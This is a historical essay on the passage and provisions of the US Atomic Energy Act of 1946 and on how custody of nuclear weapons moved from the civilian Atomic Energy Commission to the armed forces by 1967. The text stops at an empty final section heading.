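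The first version let the board appeal to the President against any decision of the commission. McMahon warned that the officers would be able to "check every phone call, every memorandum written and the hiring of all personnel", because a board that could appeal any decision would also have a right to know about everything the commission did. Morrow added that once Congress had accepted that the armed forces should have a voice in policy, Presidents would rarely reject their appeals. A President who overruled his generals on national security would have to answer for it if anything went wrong, a risk he could avoid by agreeing with them.

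Reporters asked Truman about the proposal at his news conference on 14 March. According to the Truman Library (1946) transcript, he said that the military should be consulted, but that it was a mistake to believe that "only the military can guard the national security". He wanted full responsibility to rest with a civilian group answerable to him, and said that such a group would not hamper the armed forces because he was also Commander in Chief. When a reporter suggested that the Vandenberg amendment might meet this test, Truman replied that he had not read it. When another asked whether he supported McMahon's position, he pointed to his February letter.

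This was little help to a chairman who was losing ten to one, but Truman's answer contained a standard for judging the amendment. He accepted consultation and rejected anything that would take final responsibility away from the civilians. The March version came close to doing that.

Public opposition was louder. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, denounced the proposal as "military fascism". On 18 March the newspaper of the Congress of Industrial Organizations attacked military control, and the coalition of scientists, unions and women's groups that had fought the May–Johnson bill resumed its campaign. They could cite recent examples of military secrecy. Earlier that month Shields Warren, a Navy doctor who had studied the victims of the bombs in Japan, had told a meeting of cancer researchers that for security reasons he could not discuss the type or quantity of radiation involved.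 Military authorities had also stopped a scientist from reading a paper on how slow neutrons affect the human body, although the meeting's printed programme already included a summary.

In early April Vandenberg offered a weaker version that changed only a few words, and McMahon accepted it. The March text is usually described as covering whatever the board judged to bear on "the common defense and security". The final text covers matters that the officers, now called a committee, deem to relate to "military applications". The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1965) reprints the law as enacted, which uses both phrases but makes "the common defense and security" the "paramount objective" of the whole Act. The March test was therefore broad enough to put everything the commission did before the board, if all of it had to serve that objective.

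Suppose the commission wanted to hire a physicist with left-wing friends for a laboratory that made radioactive materials for hospitals. Under the March version, the board could have taken the hire to the President as a security question, but under the April version it would have had to show that the laboratory's work was a military application.

Vandenberg also changed the appeal process. The March board could go directly to the President. The committee that replaced it had to take its complaint to the Secretaries of War and the Navy, and the complaint went to the President only if one of them agreed with it. Both secretaries were the officers' civilian superiors, and the President could dismiss them, so he would seldom have to overrule a general in person.

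The weaker version still left the officers with considerable power. The words "which the Committee deems" let them decide what counts as a military application, and the law's examples include the manufacture and storage of bombs and the control of information about them. These matters made up most of the programme in 1946. The protest had kept the armed forces out of civilian research and the commission's staffing, but they still had a role in the work they cared about most.

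### Through the Senate and the House

With that settled, the bill passed the Senate easily. On 1 June the senators debated it for a little more than two hours, according to Time, added two minor amendments and approved it by voice vote. Johnson, whose own bill had failed in the Senate, did not block it. The Senate's version provided for a full-time civilian commission of five members, the military liaison committee and a board of nine civilian advisers.

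The bill met more resistance in the House, where it went to the Military Affairs Committee, still chaired by Andrew May. It reached a vote only on 20 July, after a good deal of manoeuvring. By then senators were investigating May's dealings with wartime munitions makers, which probably weakened his authority. Helen Gahagan Douglas, who sponsored the bill in the House, had to defend what remained of its provisions for sharing information against the charge that they would give away the secret of the bomb. She answered, as scientists had since the previous October, that the American advantage in weapons could only be temporary, whereas open research could keep the country ahead in science. The House passed the bill by 265 votes to 79, but with amendments that reopened two settled questions.

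One amendment put a military representative on the commission. An officer on the liaison committee could object to a decision, but a commissioner could vote on it and bargain over it with his four colleagues. A military commissioner would also have been in an odd position towards Truman, since an officer on active duty takes orders from his superiors in the War or Navy Department as well as from the President.

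The other amendment removed the Senate bill's patent provisions. These barred private patents on atomic weapons and on the making of fissile material, and provided for compulsory licences on other atomic inventions. The House majority saw them as an attack on private enterprise.

A conference committee from both houses had to reconcile the two texts. Time reports that the senators, led by Vandenberg, insisted on an all-civilian commission and the House backed down on the military seat. Senator Eugene Millikin, a Republican from Colorado, spoke for ninety minutes in favour of the Senate's section on patents. Atomic Insights quotes Miller's explanation that Millikin had studied the House's objections and concluded that only the Senate version could both protect secrecy and serve the public in a field "developed entirely at taxpayers' expense".

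Both of Millikin's reasons are sound. Ordinary patents require publication, which conflicts with a law that makes weapon designs secret. And companies that had worked for the Manhattan District under government contract could otherwise have claimed private rights in discoveries that the public had paid for. The Atomic Insights article suggests a self-interested motive, that Millikin had investments in oil shale and wanted to hold back a competing source of energy. But his reasons are sound whatever his motive, and Truman, who had no stake in oil shale, had asked for the same rule in February.

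*The McMahon Bill* says that the conference removed most of the House's substantive amendments. House members who wanted soldiers inside the commission got part of what they wanted, because the Act requires the head of the commission's Division of Military Application to be a member of the armed forces. This required an explicit exception to the old rule against officers in civil posts, the only one in the law's provisions on organisation. The officer serves under the five commissioners rather than as one of them. The final law was also harsher on secrecy than the original bill, and *The President and the Bomb* attributes its heavy penalties to changes made late in the process.

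Both houses accepted the conference text on Friday, 26 July. The Congressional Record (1946) shows the Senate agreeing that day to meet again on Saturday because the session was almost over. Truman signed the Act on 1 August, and Congress adjourned the next day. The approaching deadline probably helped the senators in conference. If the House had insisted on its amendments, the bill would have died with that Congress, and the Army would have kept running the programme under its wartime powers.

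### What decided the outcome

Vandenberg influenced the final text more than anyone except its drafters. In October 1945 he held up the May–Johnson bill in the Senate. In March he gave the armed forces a formal role in the McMahon bill through a liaison committee, and in April he reduced that role. With the committee settled, the Senate passed the bill in an afternoon. In July he refused to let the military's role grow again. Conservatives could follow him because he was a senior Republican and nobody could suspect him of weakness on defence.

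Vandenberg's record should be read with some caution, however, because a politician in the middle usually ends up on the winning side by moving to where the votes are. In March he was willing to give officers a right of appeal over everything the commission did, but he gave that up within a few weeks under pressure from outside the Senate. The change from "common defense and security" to "military applications" is therefore the clearest success of the scientists and their allies in 1946. Ten of the eleven committee members had voted for the broad version, and outside pressure explains the retreat better than anything else that happened in between.

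The scientists did much worse on secrecy, the question that mattered most to them and had brought them into politics. Although civilians would administer it, the final law was stricter on weapon information than anything they had attacked in October. The spy case explains most of this defeat, because the spy was a physicist and that made it hard for the scientists to argue for openness. But the case did not produce military control. Five months after the arrests, the House voted by more than three to one for a bill that moved the programme out of the Army, even though its members wanted an officer on the commission. Since fear of espionage did not keep Groves in charge, support for civilian management must have been wider than the scientists' movement.

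Truman's part is the hardest to judge. Nearly everything he asked for in February is in the Act, including the ban on serving officers as commissioners and the patent rules. The main exceptions are the size of the commission and the freedom of research. But his own staff had drafted the bill, so this does not show that his letter persuaded anyone. His most important steps came before the hearings on the bill began, when he dropped May–Johnson and his staff produced an alternative. After that he did little in public. If he had endorsed the March amendment when reporters asked, McMahon would have had almost no one left to appeal to. Truman declined to read it, which left the protest to settle the matter.

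None of these four influences explains the Act's most radical provision, government ownership of all fissile material. Every draft, from Bush and Conant's wartime proposal to Miller and Newman's bill, called for strong federal control. The House fought over patents, but neither chamber seriously contested the monopoly. Senators who would have resisted public ownership of coal mines accepted it for plutonium with little argument, partly because the government already owned the plants and no private company was asking to buy them.

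## What the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 provided

Congress expected to revise the law. It wrote in the first section of *An Act For the development and control of atomic energy* that "unknown factors are involved" in the subject and that any law would be revised from time to time. *AEA1946 and Amendments 1975*, from The President and the Bomb, lists amendments from 1948, 1949 and 1950, and Congress passed a new Atomic Energy Act in 1954.

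The 1946 Act has twenty-one sections and settles four of the five questions of control. A civilian commission owns the fissile material and the plants, runs production and has custody of the bombs. The President, Congress and the courts each have some power to oversee the commission. The Act has no provision on who may order the use of a bomb.

### The commissioners and their staff

The President appoints the five commissioners with the Senate's consent and picks the chairman. He must tell the Senate each nominee's experience and qualifications. Three members make a quorum. The commissioners serve full-time, may hold no other job, and are paid $15,000 a year ($17,500 for the chairman).

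The first commissioners' terms ran only until 1 August 1948, two years after Truman signed the Act. After that the normal term was five years, with the first set of terms staggered so that one seat fell vacant each August from 1949. A new President taking office in January would therefore need more than two and a half years to fill three of the five seats, unless a commissioner resigned or died.

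This arrangement depended on the Senate, and it failed the first time it was tried. In 1948 Truman renominated the sitting commissioners for staggered terms of one to five years. In a statement of 3 July (Truman Library, 1948), he complained that Republican leaders had refused to let the Senate consider the nominations and that Congress had extended the existing terms instead. He thought this brought "partisan politics" into the programme. He signed the extension anyway, because otherwise all five terms would have ended on 1 August and he could have made only temporary appointments.

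The President could remove a commissioner for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In 1935 the Supreme Court had read the same three grounds in another statute as ruling out dismissal for any other reason, so Congress knew the effect of this wording. The President could not dismiss commissioners over a policy disagreement, such as whether they were making too few bombs. He did not need to, because the Act let him decide how many bombs to make.

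The Act placed a general manager under the five commissioners to carry out whatever administrative work they assigned him. This position replaced the powerful administrator proposed in the May–Johnson bill. The President appointed the general manager with the Senate's consent, and the commissioners could only make recommendations about hiring or removing him. The Act gave him no fixed term and no protection from dismissal. He could therefore owe his job more to the White House than to the commissioners who directed him.

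The commissioners appointed the heads of the four divisions: research, production, engineering and military application. Only the last of these posts was reserved for a military officer, as was no other post inside the Commission, and Congress made up the difference between his service pay and the $14,000 salary of a division head. The commissioners decided which of their functions each division would exercise. However, they could not let the Division of Research award research contracts to outsiders, probably because its own scientists would have been competing with the applicants.

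### The scientists' committee and the officers' committee

The President appoints the nine members of the General Advisory Committee "from civilian life" for six-year terms. The committee advises the Commission on scientific and technical matters and must meet at least four times a year. The Commission does not have to ask for its advice or follow it, and the committee has nobody to appeal to if the Commission ignores it.

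The Military Liaison Committee has much stronger rights. The Secretaries of War and the Navy choose its members and set their number. Under the April compromise, the Committee decides which matters relate to military applications, and the Commission must consult it on all of them and keep it fully informed. Section 2's examples of such matters include the use and storage of bombs and the allocation of fissile material for military research.

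The Committee must in turn tell the Commission about all atomic energy activities of the two departments, including those with no bearing on a current decision. Congress evidently didn't want the services running a separate atomic programme the Commission knew nothing about.

The Committee can make written recommendations, which the Commission is free to reject. It can appeal through the Secretaries to the President, whose decision is final, only if it concludes that something the Commission has done, plans to do or has failed to do is adverse to either department's responsibilities under the Constitution, laws or treaties. An officer's view that the Commission made a poor choice is therefore not enough on paper, but the limit is weak in practice because the laws make the Army and Navy responsible for fighting wars, and almost any decision about bombs affects that.

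### What the Commission owned

Section 5 gave the Commission title to all fissile material under American jurisdiction, "now or hereafter produced". Others could hold it with the Commission's permission but could not own it. The definition covered plutonium, enriched uranium and any other material the Commission determined could release substantial energy through a chain reaction. If physicists found another bomb material, the Commission could bring it under the monopoly without asking Congress, but would have to compensate anyone who already owned some.

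Section 4 makes the Commission the exclusive owner of plants that produce fissile material, since its title to the material would have meant little if private companies could build their own plants. It is a crime for anyone else to own such a plant or to produce fissile material without authority. Anyone who manufactures or acquires production equipment needs a licence, and the term covers important parts especially designed for that equipment. A company that made the porous barriers for Oak Ridge's gaseous diffusion plant could therefore need a licence even if it never handled enriched uranium. Section 5 also forbids private imports and exports of fissile material, and bars anyone subject to the Act from taking part in its production abroad, "directly or indirectly".

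The exception for research facilities covers only those that are useful for research and that, in the Commission's opinion, cannot produce enough material for one atomic weapon "within a reasonable period of time". Congress did not define a reasonable period. A small reactor that made one gram a day would take 17 years to produce the 6.2 kilograms in a Nagasaki-type bomb, and one that made 100 grams a day would take two months. The first would almost certainly qualify and the second would not, but the Commission had to set the limit between them.

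The Commission could keep the wartime contractors, rather than civil servants, running the publicly owned plants. General Electric could go on operating Hanford with its own engineers and managers, as it had for the Army, while the government owned the plant and the plutonium. The contracts had to forbid subcontracting without the Commission's permission and require reports, frequent inspections and compliance with its security rules.

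The Act was less strict about ordinary uranium, which cannot go straight into a bomb. Private miners could own and sell it, but once it was mined they needed a licence to transfer more than trivial quantities. The Commission could buy the ore at guaranteed prices or take it and pay compensation. The Act also reserved the uranium in public lands for the government. The rules were lightest for radioactive by-products, which are useful in medicine and cannot explode. The Commission could give them away, with preference for research and medical treatment.

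Congress also wanted private industry to develop atomic energy eventually. Once a civilian use became practical, the Commission had to report on it to Congress through the President. After ninety days of congressional session, it could issue licences, which could not be exclusive and had to guard against new private monopolies. But section 7 ruled out a licence for any activity that produced fissile material as a by-product, apart from the arrangements for research and for the Commission's own plants. A reactor that runs on natural uranium always makes plutonium, so the clause excluded the most obvious kind of private power station. Congress could not easily have removed it without giving up the government's monopoly. The Commission itself could sell surplus power from its production plants to utilities.

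### Making, holding and using bombs

Section 9 required the President to transfer to the Commission "all atomic weapons and parts thereof", along with the material and plants. Section 6 made it unlawful for any person to manufacture, transfer or acquire an atomic weapon unless the Commission authorised it. Section 18 defined "person" to include the United States and its agencies, except the Commission and its staff. The Army and the Navy were therefore persons under the Act, and an officer who deliberately took a bomb without authority would have faced up to five years in prison, or up to twenty if he meant to help a foreign country.

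The Act required the President to decide at least once a year how much fissile material the Commission should produce, and whether it could make bombs and how many. The Commission could make bombs only to the extent of his "express consent and direction". If he did nothing for a year, it would lose that authority, and an official who wanted more bombs would have to get his signature. This kept production from continuing out of habit, but the President did not have to explain his decision to anyone.

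Section 6 also lets the President order the Commission to give the armed services fissile material or finished bombs for any purpose he thinks national defence requires, or to let them make their own weapons. The Act limits neither the number of weapons nor how long the services may keep them, and the President does not have to consult the Commission first. After a long public argument over civilian and military control, Congress had therefore made civilian custody the default but let any President end it by order at any time.

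The President and the Bomb notes that the Act does not deal with launching nuclear weapons, although people often cite it as the only formal statutory basis for the President's authority to launch them. Section 6 mentions "use" as the purpose of a delivery, which concerns who physically has the weapons. Section 2 lists the use of bombs among the matters on which the Commission must consult the liaison committee. Neither clause covers who may order an attack. In 1946 the President's power to do so rested on his position as Commander in Chief and on the practice that followed Nagasaki. But under the Act, from 1947 he would have to order a civilian agency to release a bomb before a general could drop it.

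### Secrecy and oversight

Section 10 defined "restricted data" as all data on the manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of fissile material, or the use of fissile material to produce power, except what the Commission had decided could be published safely. On a literal reading, a physicist who privately worked out something about bomb design would have created restricted data without ever seeing a government document. Anyone who passed on restricted data with reason to believe that it would injure the United States or help a foreign country faced up to ten years in prison. If they intended either result, the limit was twenty years, and a jury could recommend life imprisonment or death if they intended to injure the United States. Prosecution under this section required the Attorney General's express direction. The Commission could not exchange information on industrial uses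 with other countries until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed.

Szilard and his allies had warned in 1945 that a commission with its own security rules could hide the policies people might want to criticise. The Act only partly addressed this concern. The public still had to trust the Commission's judgement about what to release, but the Commission had to keep the Joint Committee, a new committee of both houses, "fully and currently informed", and the officers on the liaison committee had a similar right to information on military matters. The Commission also had to report to Congress every January and July. Congress could exempt part of the Commission's spending from ordinary accounting, but only through an appropriation law.

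Section 14 immediately applied the judicial review provisions of the new Administrative Procedure Act to the Commission, so a company or university could challenge a decision in court. But many of the Commission's powers depended on "the opinion of the Commission", so a judge would have had little to examine beyond whether the Commission really held that opinion.

### The two bills and the Act compared

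The table sets the Act beside the two bills as they stood when Congress received them.

| | May–Johnson bill, October 1945 | First McMahon bill, December 1945 | The Act, August 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Nine, part-time | Five, full-time | Five, full-time, all civilians |
| Terms | Indefinite | Apparently no fixed term | Two years for the first members, then five years, with one seat expiring each year |
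| Removal | President's power limited | Apparently whenever the President chose | By the President, for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance |
| Military roles | Officers could be administrator or deputy | None; officers could not hold civil office and no military body existed | Military Liaison Committee with a route to the President; an officer heads one division |
| Ownership | Commission holds raw materials, plants, information and patents | Government is sole owner and producer of fissile material | Commission owns all fissile material and all production plants except small research facilities |
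| Custody of bombs | Commission takes over materials and plants; position of finished bombs unclear | Commission | Commission, until the President orders delivery to the armed forces |

The Act follows the first McMahon bill most closely on ownership, which hardly anyone in Congress contested. On the commissioners' tenure, it moved partway back towards May–Johnson. White House lawyers wrote the McMahon bill in December, after the White House had complained that it could not direct the commission proposed in May–Johnson, which would explain why they let the President dismiss commissioners. The final Act gave commissioners security of tenure, but only for fixed terms, and took the largest decisions about weapons away from them.

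In his letter of February 1946, Truman asked for full-time civilian commissioners and a government monopoly, and the Act provided both. He did not ask for the power to dismiss commissioners at will. Because the Act let him set production every year and order weapons delivered, that power would have mattered mainly for civilian research and secrecy.

### A university applies for plutonium

Suppose that in 1947 a university chemist wants ten grams of plutonium to study how the metal dissolves in acid. She cannot buy it, because the Commission owns all of it, and possessing it without permission is a crime. So the university applies to the Commission under section 5.

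The Act favours her application. Congress directed the Commission to distribute enough material for "widespread independent research", as far as practicable, and allowed it to do so without charge. Because her work is research, she does not need the separate licence required of industrial users. But the Commission may first set aside what it needs for its own work and for future development. In 1947 the same plutonium could go into bombs, so the Commission could easily cite those needs as a reason to refuse her.

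The Commission must then check several things.

1. Would the university end up with enough for a weapon? Ten grams is less than a five-hundredth of what the Nagasaki design needed, so it passes easily.
2. Would the material be used under American jurisdiction? It cannot go to a foreign government or to a laboratory abroad.
3. Would giving it to this university be "inimical to the common defense and security"? This is a matter for the Commission's own opinion.
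4. Can the laboratory meet the Commission's safety standards?

The limit of less than a bomb's worth applied to each applicant separately. Seven universities could each lawfully hold a kilogram of plutonium, which would be enough for a weapon if they combined it. The Commission would have had to prevent this through the third check or by keeping the amounts small, which it had good reason to do because plutonium was so scarce.

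The university's next obligations depend on who pays for the work. If the Commission funds it under section 3, the university must agree in writing to give no one access to restricted data until the Federal Bureau of Investigation has reported on that person's character, associations and loyalty and the Commission has cleared them. The clause imposing this condition covers research arrangements, production contracts and licences, but does not list the distribution of material to an independent researcher. An independently funded chemist might therefore avoid the investigation, but she would still commit a crime if she passed on restricted data with reason to believe it would harm the country.

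Whether a chemist could publish her results is harder to predict. The Commission cannot add its own ban on publication to a research agreement, because section 3 allows only restrictions already in law. But a paper on how plutonium dissolves might count as data on the production of fissile material, because Hanford used chemistry to separate plutonium from irradiated uranium. If it did, the Commission would have to decide that the results were safe to publish before she could send them to a journal without legal risk.

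The Commission still owns the plutonium after it arrives. It can inspect the work, and it must recall the material if the chemist breaks the safety rules or uses it for something she did not describe in her application. If the university later built a small reactor that qualified for the research exception, it could lawfully make plutonium there, but the Commission would own that too. The Commission would pay compensation if the work was privately financed, and a university that thought the amount too low could take half of it and sue for the rest.

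### The Navy objects to a plan for storing bombs

Suppose next that the Commission decides to keep every bomb at one inland site, and the Navy wants some of them near a port. Section 2 lists storage as a military application, so the Commission must consult the Military Liaison Committee and keep it informed as the plan develops. Officers can object at that stage, because the right of referral covers proposed actions as well as completed ones. The Committee recommends in writing a second site near the coast, and the commissioners consider the recommendation and reject it.

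The appeal continues only if the Committee concludes that the plan is adverse to the responsibilities of the War or Navy Department. The Act contains no rule for how the Committee votes. If the Army's members were satisfied with an inland site, they might stop the Committee from reaching that conclusion, and the Navy's members have no right to refer a matter by themselves. The Secretary of the Navy could still raise it privately with the President, as any department head could.

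If the Committee refers the dispute, it goes to the Secretaries of War and the Navy, and either one can take it to the President even if the other thinks the Commission is right. The Act sets no deadline for any of these steps and does not suspend the Commission's plan in the meantime, so the bombs could all be inland before the President considers the case.

The Navy cannot collect the bombs itself, because it is a "person" under the Act and cannot acquire a weapon without the Commission's authority. The President can uphold the Commission or tell it to open a second site. He can also use section 6 to order it to deliver a number of bombs to the Navy, and the Commission would then no longer decide where those bombs are stored. A commissioner who refused to carry out such an order would probably give the President grounds for dismissal, since the Act lists neglect of duty as one.

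That last power does not depend on the appeal. The Navy could lose its appeal over the storage site and still receive the bombs a month later if the President changed his mind, perhaps because of an international crisis. He would not have to give the Commission a reason.

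## Who held the bombs after 1947

In December 1946, while negotiating the handover of the bombs to the Commission, the War Department asked it to let the military store some of the weapons and fissile material, according to Wainstein's *Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning*, a study for the Pentagon. The commissioners saw no need to decide yet. The Manhattan District handed over the whole stockpile in the last weeks of the year, and the Commission took charge on 1 January 1947.

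The Act made the Commission custodian of the bombs, but over the next twenty years four Presidents used their power to order the weapons delivered to the armed forces, until the Commission had no finished bombs left.

### Thirteen unassembled bombs

On 3 April 1947 the commissioners met Truman at the White House to brief him on the stockpile. Their written report left the number of bombs blank, and the chairman, David Lilienthal, told him the figure aloud, which was about 13. According to the Department of Defense's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), Truman was shocked that there were so few. None of the bombs was assembled, and there were no teams competent to assemble them.

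The bombs of these years came in two parts. The nuclear part was a small capsule of fissile material. The non-nuclear part, which included the casing and the conventional explosives, weighed several tonnes. A crew had to insert the capsule before the bomb could produce a nuclear explosion, so whoever kept the capsules could let someone else store the rest without giving them a usable weapon.

In January 1947 the War and Navy Departments created the Armed Forces Special Weapons Project, under Groves, to take over the Manhattan District's purely military work. Its men guarded the storage sites, while the Commission had custody of the weapons inside. By 1950 the Commission had 11 employees at one site, Baker, and the armed forces had about 500 people there, including two assembly teams of 77 and some 200 guards. The Commission had too few staff to manage without the servicemen, who inspected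 and maintained the bombs under its supervision at Baker and the other sites.

Eleven civilians could not have kept 500 servicemen away from a bomb by force. Civilian custody depended on everyone at the site accepting that nobody was allowed to remove a weapon without the Commission's release, and that an officer who did so would be committing a crime.

### The military's case and the Commission's reply

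In November 1947 General Lewis Brereton, chairman of the Military Liaison Committee, wrote to Lilienthal that the armed forces needed "actual custody of the completed weapons" to be ready to use them at any time. Brereton had asked the Army and the Navy for support, but only the Navy clearly backed him. Eisenhower, then the Army's chief of staff, did not, although he later transferred far more bombs to the military than anyone else. Lilienthal replied that only the President could change the arrangement. He also complained that the services were planning an exercise with atomic weapons without telling the Commission, though the Act required them to keep it informed.

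The argument became more urgent in the spring of 1948, after the Communist takeover of Czechoslovakia and the first trouble over Berlin. Forrestal, the first Secretary of Defense, had chosen a civilian, Donald Carpenter, to chair the Military Liaison Committee. Carpenter was a former vice-president of Remington Arms. In late May the Committee and the commissioners spent several days together at Los Alamos and the storage sites near Albuquerque.

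Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, said that the bombs were too complicated for the armed forces to look after. Specialists had to inspect and test them constantly, and this work also showed the specialists how to improve the design. He doubted that servicemen could learn this work. General Kenneth Nichols, who had succeeded Groves, replied that men could not rely on a weapon in battle unless they had already handled, assembled and repaired it. He also wanted the bombs under a single military command. Carpenter thought the armed forces could do everything except the scientists' inspections, and proposed giving the armed forces the bombs while guaranteeing the Commission access.

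The Committee also defined custody. The custodian would account for the weapons, protect them, inspect them, repair them where it could, and make them available for military training and scientific study. Its duties did not include choosing targets or ordering an attack, so on paper the services were asking only to look after the bombs.

Nichols argued their case on the grounds of unity of command. He wrote that orders should run in one line from the President to the units that would fight, and that where a task was "controlled by two masters, there is room for failure to act". He added that a commander needed to know exactly where his weapons were and in what condition, and could not plan properly if another agency kept them.

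Lilienthal argued for civilian custody on political and technical grounds. He said that using the atomic bomb would have enormous international consequences, which made it more than a larger weapon, and that Congress had deliberately kept it in civilian hands. The Commission could also inspect and improve the weapons more efficiently if it kept them. He suspected that the officers were using custody to force answers to larger questions, such as whether the United States would use the bomb and against which targets. He conceded only that the Commission could not keep custody of weapons sent to military bases overseas.

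Lilienthal's political argument was more durable than the technical objection, which training could overcome. The services' argument about readiness was also weaker in 1948 than it sounded. General George Kenney, who commanded the Air Force's long-range bombers in the Strategic Air Command, warned that the first plane could take up to five days to leave with a bomb, and a full group up to thirty days to attack. Planners could count on only two assembly teams, each able to produce one bomb every 24 to 36 hours. Kenney wanted the Air Force to control the stockpile, but he also asked for a simpler bomb, more bombs and more teams. Without these, moving the bombs into military custody would have saved little time.

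### Truman refuses

On 24 June 1948 the Soviet Union blockaded Berlin, and Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain and West Germany. The atomic bombs stayed in the United States. Forrestal and the service chiefs saw the blockade as a reason to press their request for custody of the bombs, but Truman had already made up his mind. On 30 June he told his counsel, Clark Clifford, that he would oppose transferring the bombs to the military as long as he was in the White House.

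Forrestal raised the subject with Truman on 15 July. Truman said that he alone would decide whether to use the bombs and would not let "some dashing lieutenant-colonel" decide when to attack. Forrestal answered that nobody wanted to take that decision away from him. He said the question was whether to rely on one agency to maintain bombs that another would use.

They met again on 21 July, with Lilienthal, to hear both sides. Forrestal argued that an enemy could attack during the confusion of one agency handing its weapons to another. He said military custody would also let crews train on real bombs and let commanders store the bombs closer to where they would be needed. But he said the armed forces would need four months to prepare, so a transfer could not have helped much in the Berlin crisis.

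Two days later Truman decided against him. In a public statement on 24 July he called civilian control of the whole programme, including custody of the bombs, "the proper function of the civil authorities". In his letter to Forrestal he cited public policy, the close connection between custody and weapons research, the efficiency of the existing system, and the state of the world.

According to Forrestal's diary, Truman also told him privately that the decision had to do with the coming presidential election and that they could reconsider it afterwards. The election may explain the timing, but not why Truman kept refusing after he won. In April 1949 he told the Commission's General Advisory Committee that he had decided the question and did not expect to change his mind.

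Truman's distrust of the services probably mattered too. They were quarrelling over money and missions in the spring of 1948, and at a meeting that May he handed each of the Joint Chiefs a written reprimand. James Webb, his budget director, told Lilienthal that giving atomic bombs to such "competing, jealous, insubordinate Services" was a terrible prospect. Lilienthal, who recorded the remark, was hardly neutral, but it fits what Truman had told Forrestal about the lieutenant-colonel.

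The refusal led the service chiefs to order the Special Weapons Project to train enough people to take full custody if a President ever allowed it, a result Lilienthal can hardly have wanted. By 1950 the Project had about 1,500 trained men, who were already doing the inspections and maintenance that Bradbury had thought beyond them, so the Commission had lost its technical argument for keeping custody.

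### A decision to leave use undecided

Kenneth Royall, who had helped draft the May–Johnson bill and was now Secretary of the Army, worried that the services were building their war plans around a weapon the President might not let them use. In May 1948 he asked the National Security Council, the President's senior committee on foreign and military policy, to decide whether the United States intended to use atomic bombs in a war, who would authorise their use, and what the targets would be.

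The Council's staff answered in September with a paper, NSC 30. It advised against deciding in advance whether to use atomic bombs, because the country would not gain enough from raising the question to justify the risk. It said the armed forces should plan to use every appropriate weapon, including atomic bombs, and the President would decide whether to use the bombs when the time came. The Joint Chiefs agreed. Truman said only that he would make the decision if he had to.

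Officers could therefore plan an atomic attack but could not count on carrying it out. This was inconvenient for them, but it kept the President from committing himself to an attack under circumstances he could not foresee. Lilienthal's Commission held the bombs, but NSC 30 gave it no part in deciding whether to use them.

Truman later claimed a legal basis for this arrangement. In November 1950, during the Korean War, the White House said in a statement, "By law, only the President can authorize the use of the atomic bomb." Wainstein misdates the statement to November 1946. The Act contained no such rule, and officials had inferred it from the clause on delivering weapons. In practice, civilian custody mattered more than the Act's wording, because until April 1951 the armed forces had no usable bomb unless the Commission first handed over a capsule.

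### How the armed forces got the bombs

The first permanent transfer gave the Department of Defense custody of only the bombs' non-nuclear parts. The Commission itself proposed this in March 1950, and on 14 June Truman approved the transfer of 90 sets for training. After North Korea invaded the South later that month, he agreed to send more overseas. By the end of July, 89 sets were in Britain, and the aircraft carrier *Coral Sea* received others in August. The capsules of fissile material stayed with the Commission in the United States, ready to follow by air. This arrangement greatly reduced the heavy transport needed in a crisis but left the armed forces without a usable bomb.

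Truman departed from civilian custody on 6 April 1951. Gordon Dean, who had succeeded Lilienthal, heard that the Joint Chiefs had asked for complete weapons and telephoned the White House, where he learned that Truman had already decided to approve the request. Nine capsules went to the Air Force for storage on Guam. Truman assigned them personally to General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff and a nephew of the senator, as his own representative. Dean had the impression that the President would consult the Commission before using them. *Atomic Shield*, the Commission's official history (Hewlett and Duncan 1972), describes the episode as a "break in civilian custody".

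The commissioners were also losing interest in custody. A month earlier Dean had told the Military Liaison Committee that the idea of civilian custody was already empty, since the military did so much of the work. Later that spring the Commission and the Committee jointly offered the armed forces enough capsules to match all the non-nuclear parts they held. The Joint Chiefs turned the offer down as "untimely" without explaining why.

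In September 1952 Truman approved a general rule that the Department of Defense would have custody of all weapons overseas and of as many at home as it needed for readiness. The Commission would keep the rest. The rule set no number, so the Commission's share would depend on how many bombs the services could persuade a President they needed.

Eisenhower used that rule to make large transfers. On 20 June 1953 he allowed capsules to go to Guam and to aircraft carriers, provided that no location held more capsules than bombs to put them in. During 1954 he extended this to Britain, Morocco and West Germany, and in December he approved storing weapons at bomber bases inside the United States. The Joint Chiefs argued that commanders planned to use most of their bombs in the first days of a war and needed them close by. Spreading the weapons out would also make it harder for an enemy to destroy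 them in one attack.

Wainstein gives the following holdings, which match the Pentagon's totals for 30 June of each year.

| Year | Held by the Commission | Held by the armed forces | Armed forces' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 13 | 0 | 0% |
| 1949 | 169 | 0 | 0% |
| 1951 | 429 | 9 | 2% |
| 1953 | 1,152 | 9 | 1% |
| 1954 | 1,463 | 167 | 10% |
| 1955 | 1,499 | 781 | 34% |
| 1957 | 3,578 | 2,250 | 39% |
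| 1958 | 3,385 | 4,017 | 54% |
| 1959 | 3,968 | 8,337 | 68% |

The Commission held more than twenty times as many bombs in 1959 as in 1949, but the armed forces overtook it because they received most of the new ones.

In August 1955 Eisenhower made an exception for weapons more powerful than 600 kilotons, about forty times the Hiroshima bomb. The services could store them at their bases and on ships, but the Commission kept custody. Civilian custodians had to live on bomber bases and travel on warships, and no one could insert a capsule without a custodian's approval and presence. The Joint Chiefs soon complained that if a crew loaded a bomb before the President released it, they had to take it off the plane again to insert the capsule. Charles Wilson, the Secretary of Defense, added that a civilian aboard a warship might reveal to an enemy what the ship was carrying.

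The Commission responded by appointing the commanding officers of the bases and ships as its custodians, and by February 1957 it had done so wherever the armed forces stored these weapons. This made each commander responsible for preventing his own unauthorized use of the bombs. In February 1959 Eisenhower transferred these weapons to the armed forces too. The Department of Defense's history says that the armed forces then had about 82% of the stockpile, more than the 68% in the table. The figures come with a warning that offices counted weapons differently before 1961.

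By 1966 the Commission had only about 1,800 finished weapons, roughly 6% of the total, and stored them at eight military sites. Its chairman, Glenn Seaborg, proposed transferring them to the Defense Department, which would cut 36 posts and save $293,000 a year. Few people objected by then. President Lyndon Johnson ordered the transfer in February 1967, and the two agencies signed the final agreement in March. The Commission continued to make the weapons and check their quality.

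### From custodians to coded locks

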